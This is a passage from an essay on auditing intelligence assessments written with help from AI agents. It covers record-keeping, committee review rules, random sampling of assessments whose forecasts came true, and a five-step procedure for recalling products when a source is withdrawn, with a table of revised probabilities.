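People may also start to write with later reviewers in mind. Analysts need to be able to suggest a bad idea or admit a doubt without worrying how it would sound in parliament. If they can't, they will do it by phone, and the log will become tidier and less informative. This is less of a problem with agents, which work only from what someone gives them. An official can ask a colleague for a slanted forecast over lunch, but if agents write the forecast, someone has to put the slant into an instruction, a document or an edit,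 where a reviewer can find it.

Keeping the full record is easiest to justify for judgments that could lead a government to spend large sums or use force. For a background brief, the ministry could keep a short file of instructions, document lists, estimates and edits, and delete the rest after a few months.

### What a working scheme would need

The ministry and the committee would have to agree on most of the rules before a forecast failed. The committee needs a legal right to the log, the power to summon both signatories, and a deadline, such as 30 days, for the ministry to hand over the record. An investigator should send the findings to the committee and the ministry on the same day, so that neither the ministry nor any official under investigation can hold them back. If part of the report has to stay secret, the cleared staff should still receive it, and the public should learn that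 it exists and why it is secret.

People with a stake in the verdict should not choose the reviewers. The reviewers should publish their criteria before they start, and the analysts need a chance to reply before anyone retracts their work.

The committee should also review assessments whose forecasts came true. Suppose a slanted phrase raised ten forecasts from 40% to 70%. About four of the ten events would happen anyway, and a committee that investigated only failures would miss those four. Analysts would also learn that a vague forecast is safer than a clear one. Reviewing a random sample of perhaps ten assessments a year would reduce both problems.

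The ministry also needs a way to recall its products when a source turns out to be bad, which the US agencies lacked in the Curveball case. In its announcement of February 2026, the CIA did not say whether any later products had relied on the 19 it was retracting or revising. A recall could work like this:

1. The ministry marks the source as withdrawn in its log, with the date and reason, and keeps the original record.
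2. A program follows the derivation links forward to every product whose agents received the source, and then to later products that used those.
3. A person sorts the products by whether the source supported a key judgment, supplied background or had no apparent role.
4. For the key judgments, the ministry recalculates the probability or reruns the pipeline without the source.
5. The ministry sends each recipient the new judgment and records who has acknowledged it.

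Good provenance records matter most in the second step. Suppose 12 assessments cite the trade journal's article, agents read it while preparing another 9 that don't cite it, and 4 more rely on one of those 21. A search of the endnotes would find only 12 of the 25 assessments.

The fourth step shows how serious the withdrawal is. With the earlier odds for the export order and the ban, and the 50% threshold for buying the stockpile, withdrawing the reports has these effects:

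| Independent reports still standing | Chance that the order exists | Chance of a ban | Wording | Should the minister buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90% | 70% | Likely | Yes |
| One | 75% | 61% | Likely | Yes |
| None | 50% | 48% | Roughly even chance | No |

Losing one report doesn't change the wording or the decision, but the minister should still hear about it, because the purchase now depends on a single source. Losing both reverses the decision. If the notice arrives before the ministry signs the contract, it can save $40 million. After that, the ministry can recover only what it gets by selling the mineral. The minister's office should therefore have to acknowledge each notice, and the ministry should keep sending it until the office does.
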